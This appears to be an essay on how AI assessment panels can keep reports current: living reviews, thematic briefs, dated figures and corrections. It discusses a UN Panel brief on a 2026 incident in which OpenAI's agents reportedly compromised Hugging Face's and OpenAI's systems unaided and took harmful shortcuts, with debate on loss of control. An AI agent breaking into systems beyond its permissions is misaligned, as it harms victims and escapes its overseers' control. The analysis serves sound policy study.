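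The Key Updates began because AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", as Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, 2025). The first covered capabilities and risks, and the second, by Bengio and colleagues, covered safeguards. They came out on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

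The first Key Update gave governments a very different picture from the January edition, reporting that the length of software tasks AI could complete had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, said the length had risen from 40 minutes in January to over two hours by August. Both figures imply a doubling time of about 4.4 months or slightly less.

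The spacing of the updates was less helpful. Governments waited nine months for the first update, then received two updates and a full edition in about four months. An update in May and another in September would have shortened the longest gap.

It is also unclear how many people reviewed the updates. The acknowledgements list five people for comments and other help on the first and three on the second, compared with more than 100 people and organisations for the 2026 edition. However, the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025) lists four Australian organisations as contributors to the first update, none of which the update itself mentions. Either the review was wider than the acknowledgements suggest, or the department carried over names from the main report.

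A living review is a systematic review that researchers keep current by repeating its search for studies, often every month. If a new study might change the conclusion, they redo the analysis and publish a new version; otherwise, they can simply record the study. During the pandemic, the World Health Organization kept a living guideline on drugs for covid-19. In November 2020 it advised against the antiviral remdesivir for patients in hospital. In April 2022, after a new trial, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of hospitalization. Doctors could see what had changed and which evidence had led to the change.

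Living reviews are demanding, so medical researchers usually reserve them for important questions where the evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely. Repeatedly testing a growing set of data also makes researchers more likely to find an effect by chance. An AI panel could not keep all its findings current this way, but it could do so for two or three, such as the effect of AI on young workers' jobs, where existing studies conflict and economists keep producing new ones.

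### The September brief on the Hugging Face break-in

A panel can use thematic briefs to assess events between annual reports. The UN Panel published its first, on the break-in at Hugging Face, on 21 September 2026, about two months after the company disclosed the incident on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. If the Panel had waited for its next annual report, governments would have received its assessment about ten months after the event.

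A brief in July would have had little evidence to assess. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August. METR also investigated, and Pacifici (2026) quotes a summary of its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They said they had noted any redaction by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. The Panel therefore had less than four weeks with the fullest evidence.

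Almost all of that evidence depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market. If OpenAI had published less, the Panel would have had to rely mainly on the victim's account.

#### Observation and projection

The Panel tried to separate what had happened from what might happen later. It mainly observed that OpenAI's agents compromised parts of both companies' systems without a human directing the individual steps. The Panel inferred from this and earlier research that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. It projected that the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in more capable agents. It reported that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others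 consider them highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists.

The UN Panel's press release was less careful than the brief. It acknowledged that the immediate lesson was about neglect of basic cybersecurity, and left open whether today's safeguards would work on future agents. Yet it concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which states as a present fact what the release had just treated as an open question. It also quoted a Panel member, Qinghua Lu, saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards", although the brief made no recommendations.

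News outlets mostly reported the stronger version. *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, took its headline from the press release. The UN's own news service, in a story Global Issues (2026) republished as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, wrote that "firewalls" were unravelling, a narrower technical claim that the press release did not make. The Chinese technology site IT之家 went further with the headline *联合国：不必等风险完全厘清，各国应提前管控AI智能体* (2026), meaning that countries should control AI agents early without waiting to understand the risks fully. A panel that wants to separate observation from projection has to do so in the press release too, because far more people will read it.

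The Panel's brief is also hard to compare with the Safety Report because they define loss of control differently. The brief applies the term to any case where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system. The Safety Report reserves it for cases with no clear way of regaining control. The July incident is much closer to the brief's definition than to the Safety Report's. A reader who goes from the February report to the September brief might think that the danger has arrived, when part of the change is in the definition.

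#### Review and reception

Neither the press release nor the UN Panel's web page for the brief mentions any outside review. The brief is labelled "advance unedited version", which at the UN usually means that the organisation's editors have not finished with the text, so the label doesn't show whether outside experts reviewed it. The Panel timed the release so that world leaders gathering in New York could read the brief. Sending a draft to a dozen specialists for a week would probably have caught some problems, but the Panel might have missed its best audience of the year.

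Lebanon's human rights commission was quick to use the brief. In October it published a long article, *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), which connected the findings with human rights. This is some evidence that a fast brief can reach institutions that could not investigate such an incident themselves. Ahmed also drew attention to the Panel's funding, reporting on its donors four days after the brief appeared.

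Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because agents take harmful shortcuts when a company gives them a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces its rules weakly. They think the Panel presented a company's failure of security and oversight as a technical problem with models, and gave too little weight to making the company pay for the damage.

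The two accounts of the cause are closer than the article suggests, since the Panel also blamed neglected security and training methods, both of which are a company's responsibility. The main disagreement is about remedies. Tucker and colleagues believe that liability for corporate misbehaviour already justifies action, without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. The Panel also discussed liability, but noted that causation is hard to prove and that some losses would be too large for one firm to cover. Whether liability seems sufficient depends on whether one expects more incidents like this one or a disaster that no company could pay for, and nobody can yet test the projection of such a disaster.

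Their objection to the brief's language is stronger. The Panel explained that words such as "seek" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing reward for the benefit of the group. Investigators observed text in which agents described a sacrifice. Calling this willingness is an interpretation, and the next version of the brief could label it as one.

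Tucker and colleagues also ask why the Panel chose this incident. Any panel that responds to events will favour harms that happen suddenly and make news. AI-assisted scams that spread slowly through East Africa's mobile money services, for example, will never produce a single event that clearly warrants a brief. The brief on capacity-building announced in November suggests that the Panel does not intend to respond only to news events, but it could guarantee this by reserving one brief a year for a slow-moving subject.

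### The evidence dilemma

Faster reports shorten the delay between evidence and decisions, but they do not remove the evidence dilemma. The UN Panel stresses the danger of waiting too long for evidence, while Bengio and colleagues add that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

Suppose researchers need a year to measure a harm, a journal needs six months to review their paper, and an assessment needs another six months to include it. By then the firm evidence is two years old and describes systems that few people still use. If the harm depends on how long AI agents can work unaided, that ability has grown between 11 and 102 times over those two years.

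Early action can fail just as easily. In 2024 a government might reasonably have based its rules on how much computing power a company used to train a model, because larger training runs had driven most of the progress. The following year, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl point out, models improved mostly without larger runs. Developers had found ways to get more out of a model after its initial training. Rules based only on the size of the training run would have missed much of that improvement.

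How long a government should wait for more evidence before acting depends on how bad the harm could be, how burdensome an unnecessary measure would be and whether the measure can be undone. Moderate evidence may be enough for a duty to report incidents, which is fairly easy to repeal, but banning a type of model would need more. A panel should leave that choice to governments, but it can tell them what further evidence is coming, when it should arrive and how much AI is likely to change in the meantime. For example, at METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would roughly triple while a government waited six months for a study.

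Governments could also agree in advance on a measure that takes effect when an indicator passes a threshold, so that they settle what to do before the evidence arrives. In a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions similar "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises a certain safeguard if its model reaches a certain capability. Such an agreement would work only if somebody can measure the indicator, and METR warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

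Waiting does not always produce public evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave investigators confidential information on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Waiting another year will not help a government check those conclusions unless Anthropic releases more evidence.

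### Dates, versions and corrections

A panel can publish early and stay credible if readers can tell how old each finding is, how thoroughly people have checked it, and what has changed since.

Every number that may change quickly should have a date of measurement, a named source and a date for rechecking it. The staleness formula gives the last of these. If a panel will tolerate a figure that is too low by a factor of *f*, it must recheck after *d* × log₂ *f* months. To stay within a factor of two, it must recheck after one doubling time, or every 3.6 months for task length at METR's latest rate. For the distribution of computing power, once a year would probably be enough. A dated claim might read:

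> Leading public AI models can complete half of METR's software tasks that would take a skilled person up to about 27 hours (METR, November 2026; recheck by March 2027).

Naming the source of each score also prevents confusion when published figures differ. The UN Panel gave the best score on FrontierMath in January 2025 as 19%, while Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put it at about 10% at the beginning of that year. Different testers or versions of the test could explain the gap, but a reader who has only the two numbers cannot choose between them.

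The Panel has promised a version history for the September brief, with updates at the same web address and earlier versions listed below. It should add a short list of changes to each version, so that an official who quoted the first one can quickly check whether the quotation still holds. The companies' accounts of the break-in also changed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on a personal blog, notes that OpenAI later clarified which incidents were separate and which model was not involved. The post defends such changes and argues that the real failure would be to make them silently. A panel that relied on the earlier account has to check whether its own text is still accurate.

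Corrections should distinguish mistakes from findings that newer evidence has overtaken. The references in the *Preliminary Report*'s passage on mental health seem to have been swapped, a mistake the Panel should acknowledge. The report's doubling time of four to seven months is harder to classify. The range came from a real study, but if progress had already sped up by the end of 2025, it was partly out of date when the Panel published it. A note explaining this would be more honest than replacing the range without comment.

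Confident language at a launch can make later corrections more awkward, because a routine revision then looks like a retreat. In July the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the realities set out in the report as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside" (United Nations). The Panel's own wording was better. It wrote that "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision".

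A panel should also express less confidence when its review is lighter. It could limit inferences and projections in a brief to medium confidence until outside specialists have reviewed them. Documented facts, such as the date OpenAI accepted responsibility, would not need this limit. The drawback is that confidence would then reflect the panel's procedure as well as the strength of the evidence, so each brief should state who reviewed it. The limit would also give the panel a reason to finish the review, since the panel could then raise the confidence level in the next version.

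The UN Panel's forty unpaid experts cannot meet every time a score changes. The Panel could let three or four members update numbers under rules everyone has agreed to, and require the whole Panel to approve any change to a conclusion. It should also avoid publishing small changes as they occur, because a ministry with one official working on AI cannot follow a report that changes every week, while a government with a large staff can. A one-page list of changes every three months, in all six UN languages, would give both the same chance to keep up.
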